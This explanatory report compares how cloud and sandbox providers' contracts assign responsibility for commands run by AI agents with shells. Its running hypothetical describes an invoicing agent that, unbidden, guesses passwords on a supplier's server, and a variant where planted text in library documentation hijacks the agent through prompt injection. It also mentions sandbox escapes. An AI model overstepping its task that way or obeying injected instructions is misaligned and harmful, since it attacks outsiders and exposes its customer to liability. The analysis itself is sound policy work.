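# Acceptable-use policies for hosted platforms that give AI agents a shell

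## What hosted shells for AI agents are and which contracts govern them

A hosted code-execution platform is a service that runs customers' code on the provider's computers. Many such platforms now rent machines for use by AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal. The agent works through a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. It can use the shell to edit files, install software and, where the network allows, reach the rest of the internet. Providers usually place the shell in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine meant to keep the code inside it from affecting other systems. A contract between the provider and the customer, the person or organisation that holds the account, governs what the agent may do there. The contract's acceptable-use policy (AUP) lists permitted and forbidden uses.

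The business is young and large. E2B, a company that rents sandboxes for agents, counted 40,000 sandboxes in March 2024. By June 2026 its customers had started a billion in total, and the company now puts the total above three billion. Its founders argue that agents need a separate product because they write code as they go, while older tools ran software defined in advance.

### One task from request to result

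Suppose a company's invoicing program has begun to print wrong dates, and an employee asks an agent to fix it. The agent program, which the company runs on its own server, sends the request to an AI model along with a note that a shell is available. The model cannot run commands itself, so it returns the text of a command to run the invoicing program's tests. The agent program passes that command to the sandbox, which executes it much as if a person had typed it. The tests fail, and the shell prints an error with a file name and a line number. The agent program includes this output in its next request to the model, which returns a second command to display the file.

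The loop repeats several more times. The model's commands rewrite the faulty line, download a newer version of an outdated date library from a public package registry, and run the tests again. Once the tests pass, the model returns a short summary instead of a command, and the agent program stops.

Three organisations took part in every round. The customer set the goal and ran the agent program. The model developer, which makes the AI model, ran the model that picked the commands. The provider ran the machine that carried them out. The sandbox company Daytona divides the work this way, according to Upstash, which sells a competing product. Daytona supplies the machine, while the agent loop and the connection to the model stay in the customer's application. The operator of the package registry also received a connection, and may never have heard of the sandbox provider.

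Customers also commonly put the agent program inside the sandbox, as E2B explains in its documentation for coding agents such as OpenCode and Devin, or buy a finished coding agent and supply little more than the request. This division of roles matters for the contracts because the parties see different information. The provider's machine receives commands without the reasons for them. The model developer receives the employee's request and the shell's output but does not control the machine.

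### Why providers regulate purpose, target and effect

A provider with a narrow service can list what customers may build on it. Deno's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for a service that hosts web applications, lists personal blogs, company websites and online shops as acceptable, and scrapers and VPNs as unacceptable.

This treatment is hard to apply to a shell, because a shell can run any program the customer installs. The same command can download a date library or malware. An administrator can use a port scanner, which checks which network services a computer exposes, to test a firewall, but an intruder can use it to find services to attack. Sending a program thousands of malformed inputs is ordinary testing when the customer owns the program. A provider that banned these tools would lose its honest software developers, while one that simply allowed them would have no grounds for acting against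 an intruder. Fly.io, a cloud host, acknowledges the difficulty in the *Fly.io Acceptable Use Policy*, where it says it would like to give a complete list but cannot predict what customers will come up with.

Most of the providers' rules therefore concern a command's purpose, its target and its effect on others. The AUP of AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, consists of six bans and names no tools. One bans any illegal or fraudulent activity, which is a rule about purpose. Another bans using the services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network or computer, which is closer to a rule about effect. Harbor Hub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) focuses on the target, forbidding customers to probe or attack any system outside their own sandboxes unless they own it or have documented authorisation to test it. Fly.io prohibits link shorteners only if they generate abuse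 complaints, so that rule depends entirely on effect.

The wording about target and effect matters more with agents. The invoicing agent might need a price list from a supplier's server, find the server locked and start guessing passwords. The employee's purpose is still to correct some dates, so a rule that considered only the customer's purpose would hardly cover the password guessing, but a rule about other people's systems does.

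With such general wording, customers cannot always tell in advance whether a use is allowed. DigitalOcean's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is expressly not exhaustive, and the company reserves the right to act against uses that the policy does not describe. The policy also forbids network connections to any host "unless you have permission to communicate with them". Under a strict reading, even downloading the date library requires permission, which the registry presumably gives by serving files to the public. A few outright bans on kinds of workload remain alongside the general rules, most notably the ban on cryptocurrency mining.

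### Four kinds of platform

General clouds such as AWS, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean rent computers for almost any purpose, including running agents. AWS last changed its acceptable-use policy in July 2021, before agents of this kind were on sale. AWS (2026) now lists a runtime and a code interpreter among the parts of AgentCore, its product for running agents. DigitalOcean has added a section on artificial intelligence and automated systems to its policy, but most of it covers what a model generates or decides, such as deepfakes, unreviewed medical advice, and automated decisions about credit or jobs. The older sections on security violations and network abuse matter more for an agent that runs commands.

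Sandbox specialists sell isolated machines that start quickly and disappear after use. Each E2B session runs in its own small virtual machine with a shell, a filesystem, a network connection and an optional desktop, and it works with any model. Modal, Daytona and Tenki sell comparable services. Although these companies build for agents, most of them do not have the most detailed rules for agents. The acceptable-use section in Daytona's *Terms of Service* (2025) has four items, including malware and unlawful activity. E2B's *Terms of Service* (2024) contain seventeen prohibitions, several of which concern conduct on the company's website. Tenki's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is the exception, with a separate section for sandboxes that covers mining, traffic relays, botnets and attempts to evade metering.

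Acceptable-use policies are harder to write for platforms that test agents, because their customers want agents to misbehave under observation. Harbor Hub runs benchmark tasks in isolated containers, and its policy depends more than the others discussed here on whether activity stays inside the sandbox. It permits tasks designed to draw out unsafe behaviour for measurement, as well as exploitation exercises against targets that are part of the task. Directing those exercises at an outside system is a violation.

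Hosted coding agents come with the agent program already built. Anysphere makes Cursor, and Cognition makes Devin and Windsurf. Their acceptable-use policies read more like a chatbot's than a cloud provider's. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has long passages on harassment, privacy and disinformation, but only one item on malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. Anysphere's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans "hacking" without defining it, in a list that also includes espionage and spamming.

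### How the documents fit together

A typical contract has three layers. The terms of service identify the parties and set out what the customer pays, who bears losses and how the relationship ends. The acceptable-use policy (AUP) governs conduct. Service-specific terms add rules for a single product. Some providers, including E2B and Daytona, put the prohibitions in the main terms instead of a separate AUP. Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026) does this through its definitions of "Prohibited Purpose" and "Prohibited Content", and exe.dev's *Terms of Service* (2026) does it in a section on restrictions.

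Acceptable-use rules carry about the same legal weight whether they appear in the main contract or in a separate policy. A provider with a separate policy normally makes it part of the main contract by reference, so violating the policy also breaches the contract. Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* goes further and classifies any violation as a material breach, which commonly entitles the other party to end a contract.

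When the layers conflict, the order of precedence determines which one applies, and that order differs by provider. AWS's Customer Agreement (2026) ranks the Service Terms above the agreement and the agreement above AWS's policies. Anysphere's AUP prevails over the customer's agreement on acceptable use, and Anyscale's *Acceptable Use Policy* prevails in any conflict. If a customer negotiated a clause allowing a security test that the AUP forbids, the clause would prevail under AWS's ordering, provided it is in the main agreement, but the AUP would prevail under Anyscale's.

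New rules for agents tend to appear first in service-specific terms. In October 2026, Cloudways (2026), a hosting brand of DigitalOcean, issued terms for its managed AI agents. These terms override DigitalOcean's general terms for that service only. Google Cloud's log of contract changes shows that it added terms for "Agentic AI Services" to its service-specific layer in April 2025. Its AUP changed much later, and the version published on 9 February (Google Cloud, 2026) still did not mention agents. The current version says that the policy applies to agentic services and AI agents, and links to examples. The nine general prohibitions are the same in both versions. The old text already covered any use of the services, so the new sentence removes a possible excuse and adds guidance, but it is hard to find conduct that it newly forbids.

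Providers also differ in how much warning they give before a change.

| Provider | Kind of platform | Where the conduct rules are | How the provider changes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | General cloud | Separate AUP | By posting a new version, or by email |
| Google Cloud | General cloud | Separate AUP | No procedure in the AUP; old versions stay online |
| DigitalOcean | General cloud | Separate AUP | By posting, at any time |
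| *Fly.io Acceptable Use Policy* | General cloud | Separate AUP | No procedure in the AUP |
| E2B | Sandbox specialist | Terms of service | By posting, with immediate effect; notice optional |
| Daytona | Sandbox specialist | Section 8 of the terms | Thirty days' notice of material changes |
| Modal | Sandbox specialist | Main agreement | In writing, signed by both parties |
| Tenki | Sandbox specialist | Separate AUP | New date on the page; other notice "where appropriate" |
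| Harbor Hub | Agent testing | Separate AUP | No procedure in the AUP |
| Anysphere | Hosted coding agent | Separate AUP | No procedure in the AUP |
| Cognition | Hosted coding agent | Separate AUP | By posting, at any time; public changelog |

Modal's rule is the most protective on paper, though it suits a negotiated contract better than one a customer accepted by opening an account. AWS, whose rule is the least protective, expects customers to check its website regularly and treats continued use after a change as consent. An agent left running for a week keeps using the service even if nobody has read the new terms, so on a plain reading its customer has agreed to them.

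The provider's contract is rarely the only one that applies. The invoicing company needs a second contract for the model, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* have the same structure, with a usage policy and service-specific terms attached. Buying the model through a cloud provider doesn't necessarily merge the two contracts. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page, Anthropic's models on Google's agent platform remain under Anthropic's terms. A company that runs Devin inside an E2B sandbox must follow Cognition's rules as well as E2B's.

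Very small providers sometimes write the most direct language about agents. Teamly's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to a customer's own conduct and "equally to any action taken by any AI agent" that the customer instructs, configures or authorises. This wording is a useful example, but it is not evidence of industry practice.

### A contractual rule, a law and a technical barrier

DigitalOcean's contract with its customers includes an acceptable-use policy (AUP) that forbids them to probe any system without permission. If a customer's agent uses a DigitalOcean machine to scan a stranger's server for weaknesses, DigitalOcean may suspend the account even if the violation was unintentional. The server's owner can complain to DigitalOcean but ordinarily cannot enforce the AUP, because the owner is not a party to the contract. Whether the scan is also a crime depends on the country and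 the facts, and a court decides that regardless of the AUP. A technical barrier, such as a network filter that drops the scan's traffic, works without a court or anyone's agreement, but it cannot distinguish a hostile scan from one that the server's owner ordered.

Laws, contracts and technical barriers overlap. Nearly every AUP forbids illegal activity, so breaking the law also breaches the contract. Contracts also forbid some conduct that is usually lawful. For example, Cognition's customers may not use its services to build a competing product. The law sometimes shapes the policy. JetBrains (2025), a maker of programming tools, explains that the law requires it to disclose how it moderates the content it hosts. Contracts can also protect technical barriers. The terms of exe.dev mention technological measures against unauthorised use, and separately forbid customers to bypass the measures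 that restrict access.

An acceptable-use policy does not change what the shell can run, so a forbidden command will run unless a separate control blocks it. The model that proposed the command may not have access to the policy unless the customer has put the rules in its instructions.

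## Who answers for a command that an agent ran

An acceptable-use policy doesn't block commands, so it matters mostly after a forbidden command has run, when the provider must decide who is responsible for the violation. The AI model has no account to close and no money to pay damages, so providers treat the command as the customer's, whether an employee typed it or an agent produced it. A contract term that makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions is called an attribution clause.

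Hosting contracts commonly hold customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including unattended scripts. This rule is older than agents, and a provider could rely on it alone when an agent runs a command. The newer clauses mostly prevent customers from arguing that they aren't responsible because none of their staff chose the command.

If an agent's act counts as the customer's, it can breach the AUP, and the provider may suspend the account. The customer may also have to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses and legal costs when an outsider brings a claim. If the agent instead damages the customer's own property, for example by deleting a database, the attribution clause helps the provider refuse compensation.

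### How providers word the rule

The broadest wording comes from zipbox, a service of Tribes, Inc. that rents disposable sandboxes for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Zipbox's *Terms of Service* (2026) treats any action in a sandbox as the customer's own, taken under the customer's direction and supervision. That includes actions the customer neither intended nor foresaw, such as those caused by prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent will read, so that the model follows them), model error or autonomous tool use. The customer counts as supervising even when an agent works overnight with nobody watching, and so loses the most natural defence, that nobody was supervising the agent. If a customer opens a sandbox to the public internet, zipbox may also treat whatever visitors do there as the customer's actions. These terms are hosted at an address of ngrok, a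 tunnelling service, rather than on zipbox's own domain, so they may still be provisional.

Teamly reaches nearly the same result by applying its AUP "equally" to an agent's actions. The agent's authority can come from a standing permission, such as a preset the customer chose months earlier. If the agent breaches the policy, the customer's indemnity applies even if the customer did not expressly direct that particular action. The indemnity covers regulatory investigations, fines and reasonable legal fees, which could far exceed what a small customer pays for the service.

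Harbor Hub, whose customers test agents, words its prohibitions more narrowly. The customer may not "permit or instruct" any workload or agent to do what the policy forbids. If an agent attacks an outside server against clear instructions, from a sandbox that the customer had tried to close off, the customer can argue that it neither permitted nor instructed the attack. However, Harbor Hub's *Terms of Service* separately make the customer solely responsible for the behaviour of its workloads, including code that AI agents execute. A customer could therefore comply with the AUP and still be responsible for the damage. This arrangement suits a platform whose customers often study how agents misbehave.

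Cloudways' *Managed AI Agents Service Terms* (2026) also require the customer to supervise the agent in a way that fits the task and its possible consequences. This means giving clear instructions, setting suitable limits, granting only the permissions the agent needs, and reviewing its actions and messages. Even a customer who does all this is solely responsible for everything the agent does, "whether autonomous or triggered". The duties could still matter in a dispute, since a customer who gave an agent the master password will struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

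Cloudways lets customers connect an agent to their hosting account through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. It says that a customer who does this authorises every action available through the link, including deleting servers. The customer also pays any charges from the agent's actions, and the model developer bills separately for a workflow that runs out of control.

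*AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*, from Harvard University's research computing group, FASRC, states that account holders are responsible for their agents' actions and that the agents' processes run with the account holders' privileges. On a shared cluster, the operating system labels each running program with the account that started it and uses that label to decide which files the program may open. An agent can therefore read, change or delete any file that the researcher who started it can, and the system's records will normally list its actions under the researcher's account.

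The group therefore forbids running agents with elevated privileges. It also tells researchers to use a sandbox or container where possible, watch their agents' sessions, and stop any process that behaves unexpectedly. Much of the risk on such a cluster concerns data. If an agent leaks a dataset covered by a data use agreement, a contract restricting who may see it, the account holder is responsible for the breach. This is a university's internal rule, not a commercial contract, but the technical point holds on any machine where an agent runs under its user's login.

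### Google Cloud's terms for agents

Google Cloud puts its conduct rules in the AUP and its attribution clause in the Service Specific Terms. Section 14 of those terms defines AI agents as goal-oriented systems or workflows that perform tasks for the customer, with or without supervision, and that the customer creates, orchestrates or initiates "within an Agentic AI Service". These services include Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for building and running workplace agents, and the cloud platform's other agentic features.

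Section 20(n) then makes the customer "solely responsible" for whatever the agent does, for deciding whether an agent suits the job, for authorising its access to data, applications and systems, and for exercising judgment and supervision when it works on live systems. Under this section, the invoicing company is responsible for both the password guessing and the earlier decision to let the agent reach the supplier's server.

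The definition leaves out some agents. If a company rents an ordinary virtual machine from Google and installs an open-source agent on it, then on a plain reading it has not created that agent within an Agentic AI Service, and Section 20(n) would not apply. The company would gain little from this, because the AUP governs every use of the cloud services and the rest of the contract still binds the company.

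The last sentence of section 20(n) provides that an agent's actions or tasks are not "Generated Output", the term for data or content that a generative AI service produces from the customer's data. This matters because Google indemnifies the customer against claims that unmodified Generated Output infringes someone's intellectual property, provided that the customer paid for a service on Google's list and used only Google's own models or customised versions of them. The indemnity lapses if, for instance, the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or switched off the tools meant to prevent infringement.

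If Gemini, Google's model, writes a function for reading dates and a rival company alleges that it reproduces the rival's code, Google covers the claim, provided the conditions hold. If an agent instead finds the rival's code online, copies it into the invoicing program and publishes the result, the indemnity for output does not apply, because copying and publishing are actions. Many real cases would fall between these two. When an agent writes a new function and saves it with a shell command, for example, the model generates the text but the agent saves it. The terms do not define the boundary between content and conduct, so the customer would presumably call this a dispute about content and Google would call it one about conduct.

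This indemnity concerns only intellectual property, so it never covered customers for break-ins or deleted files, and this sentence does not change that. Google separately promises to cover claims about the training data behind its models. That promise does not depend on the definition of Generated Output, so it should still apply when an agent uses one of those models.

Another part of section 20(n) probably matters more for an agent with a shell. Google disclaims all liability arising from the customer's use of third-party services, which include websites, APIs and software libraries, and its indemnities do not cover claims arising from them. An agent that fixes software uses these services constantly. The invoicing agent used an outside registry and date library within minutes of starting. Google also disclaims liability for another developer's model if the customer runs it on Google's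 platform under separate terms.

Google Cloud's *Terms Change Summary* shows that Google added these rules in stages. Google introduced agentic terms for the cloud platform on 8 April 2025 and for Workspace, its office software, on 3 December. The summary lists a new definition of "Agentic AI Services" on 29 January 2026 and again on 18 February, when Google also renumbered the sections. The section that older documents cite as 19 is now section 20.

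Google updated the AUP last. The Google Cloud AUP of 9 February 2026 lacks the current sentence on agents, but a copy stored on 25 June contains it. Google may have added the sentence in the revision of 23 June, though the log entry for that date describes only a merger with the policy for Google Maps. Either way, Google held customers solely responsible for their agents for at least ten months before the AUP mentioned agents.

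### Three cases with the same commands

Three versions of the invoicing company's story can test these clauses. In all three, the company's agent tries several hundred passwords on a supplier's server, and the supplier's records look the same.

In the first version, an employee told the agent to do it. Every clause described above covers this case, and Harbor Hub's word "instruct" fits it exactly. Using an agent is no more an excuse than using a script. If the employee broke company policy, that is between the employee and the company, because the company holds the account.

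In the second version, the employee asked only for correct dates. The agent needed a price list, found the server locked and started guessing passwords. zipbox would treat this as the company's own act, since its clause covers actions that nobody foresaw, and Teamly does not require the company to have expressly directed the individual action. Under Harbor Hub's AUP, the outcome depends on the meaning of "permit". A company that gave the agent open internet access, saw it guessing passwords and let it continue has surely permitted it. A company that told the agent to stay off other systems and stopped it at the first alert has a decent defence against the charge that it violated the policy.

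Attributing the agent's act to the company does not show that the company had an unlawful aim, so it does not establish a breach of a rule about purpose here. The guessing does breach zipbox's ban on testing another system's security without the owner's prior written authorisation, whatever anyone intended.

In the third version, an attacker has hidden a sentence in the new date library's documentation that instructs any AI agent reading it to try passwords on the supplier's server. The agent opens the file to learn how the library works, and the model treats the sentence as part of its task. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but is probably anonymous and has no contract with anyone involved.

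| Rule-maker | The agent overreached | Hidden text hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| zipbox | Customer's act, even if unforeseen | Customer's act; the terms name prompt injection |
| Teamly | Breach, with or without direction for the act | Probably the same; the AUP does not mention hijacking |
| Harbor Hub | Breach if the customer permitted it; customer responsible in any event | Breach doubtful; customer responsible in any event |
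| Cloudways | Customer responsible, and its oversight open to criticism | Customer responsible |
| Google Cloud | Customer responsible, for agents within the definition | Same; section 20(n) does not mention hijacking |
| Harvard FASRC | Account holder responsible | Account holder responsible |

Only zipbox's policy mentions prompt injection. The general clauses in the other policies seem broad enough to cover it, but a customer could contest some of them. Teamly's policy applies to agents that the customer instructs, configures or authorises. The customer did configure this agent but did not authorise the password guessing, and the agent was briefly following someone else's instructions. Teamly could best respond by citing another sentence in its policy, which makes the customer responsible for every action under the account.

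The closest older case is a stolen password, where a stranger also misuses the customer's account and the contract usually leaves the customer to deal with the consequences. zipbox, for example, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts and asks them to report unauthorised use promptly. Changing a stolen password shuts the intruder out, but a customer whose agent reads documentation containing malicious instructions may have no compromised password to change, and the next library's documentation may contain similar instructions.

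### Whether strict responsibility is fair

The argument for these clauses begins with the customer's control over the agent. The customer picks the agent, writes its instructions and decides which passwords and networks it can use. The invoicing company could have blocked the agent from reaching the supplier's server, while the provider did not know the supplier existed.

The provider also usually cannot see what anyone intended. Cloudways says it cannot see or control the traffic between an agent and its model, and it does not monitor the data that flows through the agent. To the provider, all three versions of the password story look like the same series of login attempts. If responsibility depended on intent, every deliberate intruder could blame the agent, and the provider would have no way to check.

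Employment law offers some support as well, since employers generally answer for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even careless or forbidden ones. One common justification is that the employer profits from the work and can organise it safely. However, an employer is usually not liable when an employee goes off on a wholly private venture. A zipbox customer has no equivalent exception, however far the agent strays from its task.

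However, a careful customer may be unable to foresee or prevent what an agent does. Cloudways offers ready-made instruction files that describe limits on an agent's behaviour, but its terms warn that those limits are guidance, not technical controls, and "may not be followed". The same terms require customers to take precautions that include clear instructions, which an agent can ignore even when they are well written. Tighter permissions are more reliable, but an agent needs some access to be useful and can do damage with whatever it has. A person could approve each command before it runs, but this would take up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

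Strict responsibility also puts little pressure on the company best placed to change the model's behaviour. A customer can contain an agent that tends to overreach, but the model developer can try to train the tendency out for all customers at once. Google is both the developer and the provider of Gemini on Google Cloud. Its systems receive the prompts, which weakens the argument that the provider cannot see intent. It is less clear how much Google can learn from the prompts afterwards, because it promises not to store them outside the customer's account for longer than it reasonably needs to produce the output, unless the customer permits it.

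zipbox also limits its own liability to 100 dollars or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, but states no limit on the customer's indemnity to zipbox. Some countries restrict one-sided standard terms of this kind, and Google revised its general cloud terms in November 2023 to comply with Australia's law on unfair contract terms. Whether such a law would defeat an attribution clause would depend on the country and the customer.

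These objections are stronger against the indemnities than against the AUPs. A provider that notices an attack leaving its network has to stop it no matter who was at fault, and attributing the agent's actions to the customer lets the provider act without investigating first. An unlimited indemnity is much harder to justify when the customer took every sensible precaution and a stranger used hidden text to take control of the agent. A contract could let the provider stop the activity regardless of fault, but require the customer to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Harbor Hub does the reverse, considering the customer's conduct when deciding whether it broke the policy but holding it responsible for the workload regardless.

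### Electronic agents in American contract law

American law has dealt with a milder version of this problem. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the US states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and nearly every state has adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond to electronic messages without review by an individual. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted.

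In their official comments, the drafters treat such a program as a tool and say that the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipated programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

An agent with a shell can easily trigger this rule. If the invoicing agent replaces the old date library with a commercial one and accepts a yearly licence during installation, the company cannot escape the licence merely by showing that no person read it. The Act lets an individual undo certain errors made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as pressing the wrong key, but it does not protect a business whose own program made the error. The general law of mistake governs most other errors. Teamly's contract goes further and treats customers as having read and accepted the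 terms of every service they connect to an agent, whether or not they have.

The Act is a weaker precedent for the password guessing because it applies to transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and the supplier did not agree to the attack. The supplier would have to claim compensation under other law, such as negligence, where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Under a strict attribution clause, that question does not matter. Computer-crime law has its own tests of authorisation and intent.

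The provider's contract does not bind the supplier either, so the supplier may try to sue the provider or the model developer as well as the company. The provider may then rely on the attribution clause when seeking to recover its costs from the customer.

### Proposals to make the developer liable

Bills in the US Congress would give the supplier a clearer claim against the model developer. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026. The discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman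 Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but not liability to third parties.

In the invoicing company example, such a rule would probably change little if the employee ordered the attack, because somebody intended it. If the agent overreached, the supplier could turn to the developer, which probably has more money than a small customer and more influence over the model. The hijacking is harder to classify because the attacker intended the password guessing, but the customer and the developer did not. The result would depend on whose intention counts under the final text.

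A developer's liability to the supplier would not by itself free the customer from responsibility. The provider could still treat the attack as the customer's violation and suspend the account. A developer that paid the supplier might also try to recover the money through its own contract with the customer, unless the statute prevented it. A rule aimed at developers might not cover a company that only rents out the machine. It would cover Google as the developer of Gemini, but perhaps not when another developer's model runs on Google's cloud.

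The SAFE AI Act is still a draft with one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the narrower CLAIM Act earlier, in October. It would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have since revived the argument over who should pay. In it, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use an AI system.

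## What workloads providers forbid, and why

Customers are responsible for whatever their agents run, so they need to know which workloads a provider forbids. The table below compares eight providers. Microsoft sets its rules in the terms for its online services, which include the Azure cloud. Vercel hosts web applications. GitHub (2026), a site where programmers store and share code, provides machines through Actions, for automated jobs, and Codespaces, for writing and testing code. The other five are DigitalOcean, Modal, E2B, Tenki and Harbor Hub.

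"Banned" means the provider's rules name the activity or describe it closely. "Permission" means the provider may allow it in writing. "Not named" activities may still be forbidden, because a broader rule, such as a ban on unlawful use, often covers them.

| Workload | Microsoft | DigitalOcean | GitHub | Vercel | Modal | E2B | Tenki | Harbor Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Banned | Permission | Banned | Not named | Banned | Not named | Permission | Permission |
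| Relays and proxies | Not named | Open ones banned | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named | Banned | Not named |
| Botnets | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Banned | Not named |
| Spam | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Not named | Only against E2B itself | Banned | Banned |
| Denial-of-service traffic | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
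| Breaking out of the sandbox | Banned | Permission | Bug bounty only | Banned | Not named | Banned | Permission | Banned |
| Evading metering or limits | Banned | Banned | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named | Banned | Banned |
| Resale of compute | Not named | Not named | Banned | Banned | Banned | Permission | Permission | Permission |
| Public hosting | Not named | Not named | Production apps banned | Hot-linked media banned | File and media platforms banned | Not named | Depends on plan | Not named |

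All eight providers forbid denial-of-service traffic, which floods a computer with requests until it stops responding. Only Tenki names botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one person's control. It would be hard to run one without breaking the other providers' rules on malware or unauthorised access, though. E2B and Daytona, which sell specifically to agent builders, don't mention cryptocurrency mining.

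The largest clouds have tightened their rules on cryptocurrency mining. Microsoft allowed it with advance approval in December 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022), and TechSpot reported that it would consider approval only for testing and research on security detection. Microsoft's current terms forbid mining without exception. In 2018, AWS's free-tier terms forbade mining on free offers. AWS (2026) now forbids it on every service and prohibits customers from letting their own users do it.

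### The harm behind the bans

Mining means running repeated calculations to earn cryptocurrency. They need no data, no visitors and little network traffic, so a thief can make money from almost any stolen computer. A Google report from September 2022 found mining in 65% of cases involving compromised cloud accounts, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. The account's owner usually gets the bill. In June 2023 Google Cloud began offering customers on its premium security tier up to $1 million to cover such costs, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Thieves can also get in through an agent. If the date library that the invoicing agent downloaded contained a hidden miner, the company would pay for the processor time, and its account would also breach the ban.

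Some providers say they ban cryptocurrency mining because of the load it puts on their machines. GPUhub's *Anti-Mining Agreement* (2025) argues that mining strains its infrastructure and interferes with the education and research it wants to serve. OneClickClaw rents servers to run OpenClaw agents, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) similarly says that mining hurts performance for everyone on shared hardware. This reason is weaker when a customer pays for a whole machine. It also doesn't explain why Raff, which rents virtual machines, bans proof-of-stake in its *Acceptable use* (2026) policy. In proof-of-stake, participants lock up coins instead of competing with calculations, which takes far less computing power. Raff probably finds a single ban easier to enforce than judging each coin.

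The bans on spam and relays protect the provider's internet addresses. Cloud customers share these addresses or use them one after another, and mail servers check databases such as Spamhaus to decide which addresses to refuse. If one customer's agent sends spam, invoices from the next customer to use that address may bounce. DigitalOcean therefore forbids any action that "directly or indirectly" gets one of its addresses listed in such a database.

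A relay causes the same trouble by forwarding other people's traffic, so the recipient sees the provider's address instead of the sender's. Bans on relays can easily cover harmless uses, which some policies allow. Deno forbids forward proxies, which carry users to sites of their choosing, but allows reverse proxies, which pass visitors on to the customer's own site. Hoody (2026), which rents computers for people and their agents, lets customers send their own traffic through a VPN or through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic by passing it through several machines. Customers may also run a private VPN for people they have individually authorised.

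Hoody bans all Tor relays, while DigitalOcean names only exit nodes, the last relays before the destination. The destination sees only the exit node's IP address, so Hoody's wider ban can't only be about protecting the reputation of its IP addresses. Hoody may also want to save bandwidth.

Sandbox escapes endanger other customers because an agent that breaks out could reach their files or the provider's systems. Smaller faults can also harm other customers, such as when an agent starts a test that never finishes and leaves it running. Harbor Hub reserves the right to stop jobs that look "runaway or stuck", and DigitalOcean may require a customer to repair code that conflicts with other customers' use of the service.

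Botnets and denial-of-service attacks mainly hurt outsiders, but the victims may retaliate against the provider. DigitalOcean bans conduct likely to provoke such retaliation, including anything that leads someone to attack one of its servers.

Providers limit resale and public hosting for more commercial reasons. A reseller puts people on the provider's machines whom the provider has never dealt with, and may also compete with it on price. These limits create a problem for companies that sell their own coding agents and start a sandbox for each user. Harbor Hub allows access through a customer's own product if it is built on Harbor Hub's documented interfaces. Modal forbids customers to give any third party "direct access", so permission may depend on whether the user can type commands or only send requests to the agent. Hoody similarly lets web agencies run their clients' sites but not give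 the clients their own shell.

Some providers mainly sell public hosting, while others consider it a misuse of their machines. GitHub doesn't want Codespaces to serve a live application, and Roomote (2026), a platform for coding agents, limits its sandboxes to the customer's own development work. If the invoicing agent started a public web page in a Roomote sandbox to show the corrected dates, it would probably break the rule, although the same page would be ordinary on Vercel.

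### Mining on free credits

The following example shows why miners use free credits. Suppose a provider gives each new account $100 in credit and charges five cents an hour for one virtual processor. Running that processor costs the provider two cents an hour in electricity, equipment and capacity it could have sold. A miner earns a tenth of a cent an hour in coins from the processor and spends 50 cents to open an account. The figures are illustrative, though $100 is also what AWS gives new customers.

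The credit buys 2,000 processor-hours, which earn the miner $2 in coins, or $1.50 after paying 50 cents for the account. The provider has spent $40 and received nothing. With 1,000 accounts, the miner makes $1,500 and the provider loses $40,000.

A customer paying the normal price would spend $100 to earn the same $2, and would still lose money if the coins were worth ten times as much. On these assumptions, anyone who mines on a rented machine is probably spending somebody else's money, through free credit or a stolen account. An honest trial user can cost the provider the same $40 but may later become a paying customer.

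The miner's profit also depends on the cost of opening each account. If opening one takes $3 worth of effort, the miner loses a dollar per account. An agent that fills in registration forms could lower that cost, and Hoody explicitly forbids using AI agents to create accounts at scale. It also bans owning several free accounts unless they are attached to a paid server.

Providers also try to raise miners' costs. AWS (2025) gives sign-up credit for only one account per customer and doesn't let promotional credit pay for mining. Under its older free-tier terms, AWS may charge miners the standard rates, which would turn the $1.50 profit into a large loss. Those charges only work if AWS can collect the money, and somebody who opened 1,000 accounts under false names is unlikely to pay.

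### Rules written for agents

Most of these bans come from web hosting and are much older than agents. DigitalOcean's policy still prohibits "news bombing", which means flooding internet discussion groups with messages. Microsoft's section on high-risk use also covers an older concern, that a service failure could kill or injure someone. Customers must design their applications so that people stay reasonably safe when the service fails. The section hardly addresses the serious harm an agent could do while every Microsoft service worked as intended.

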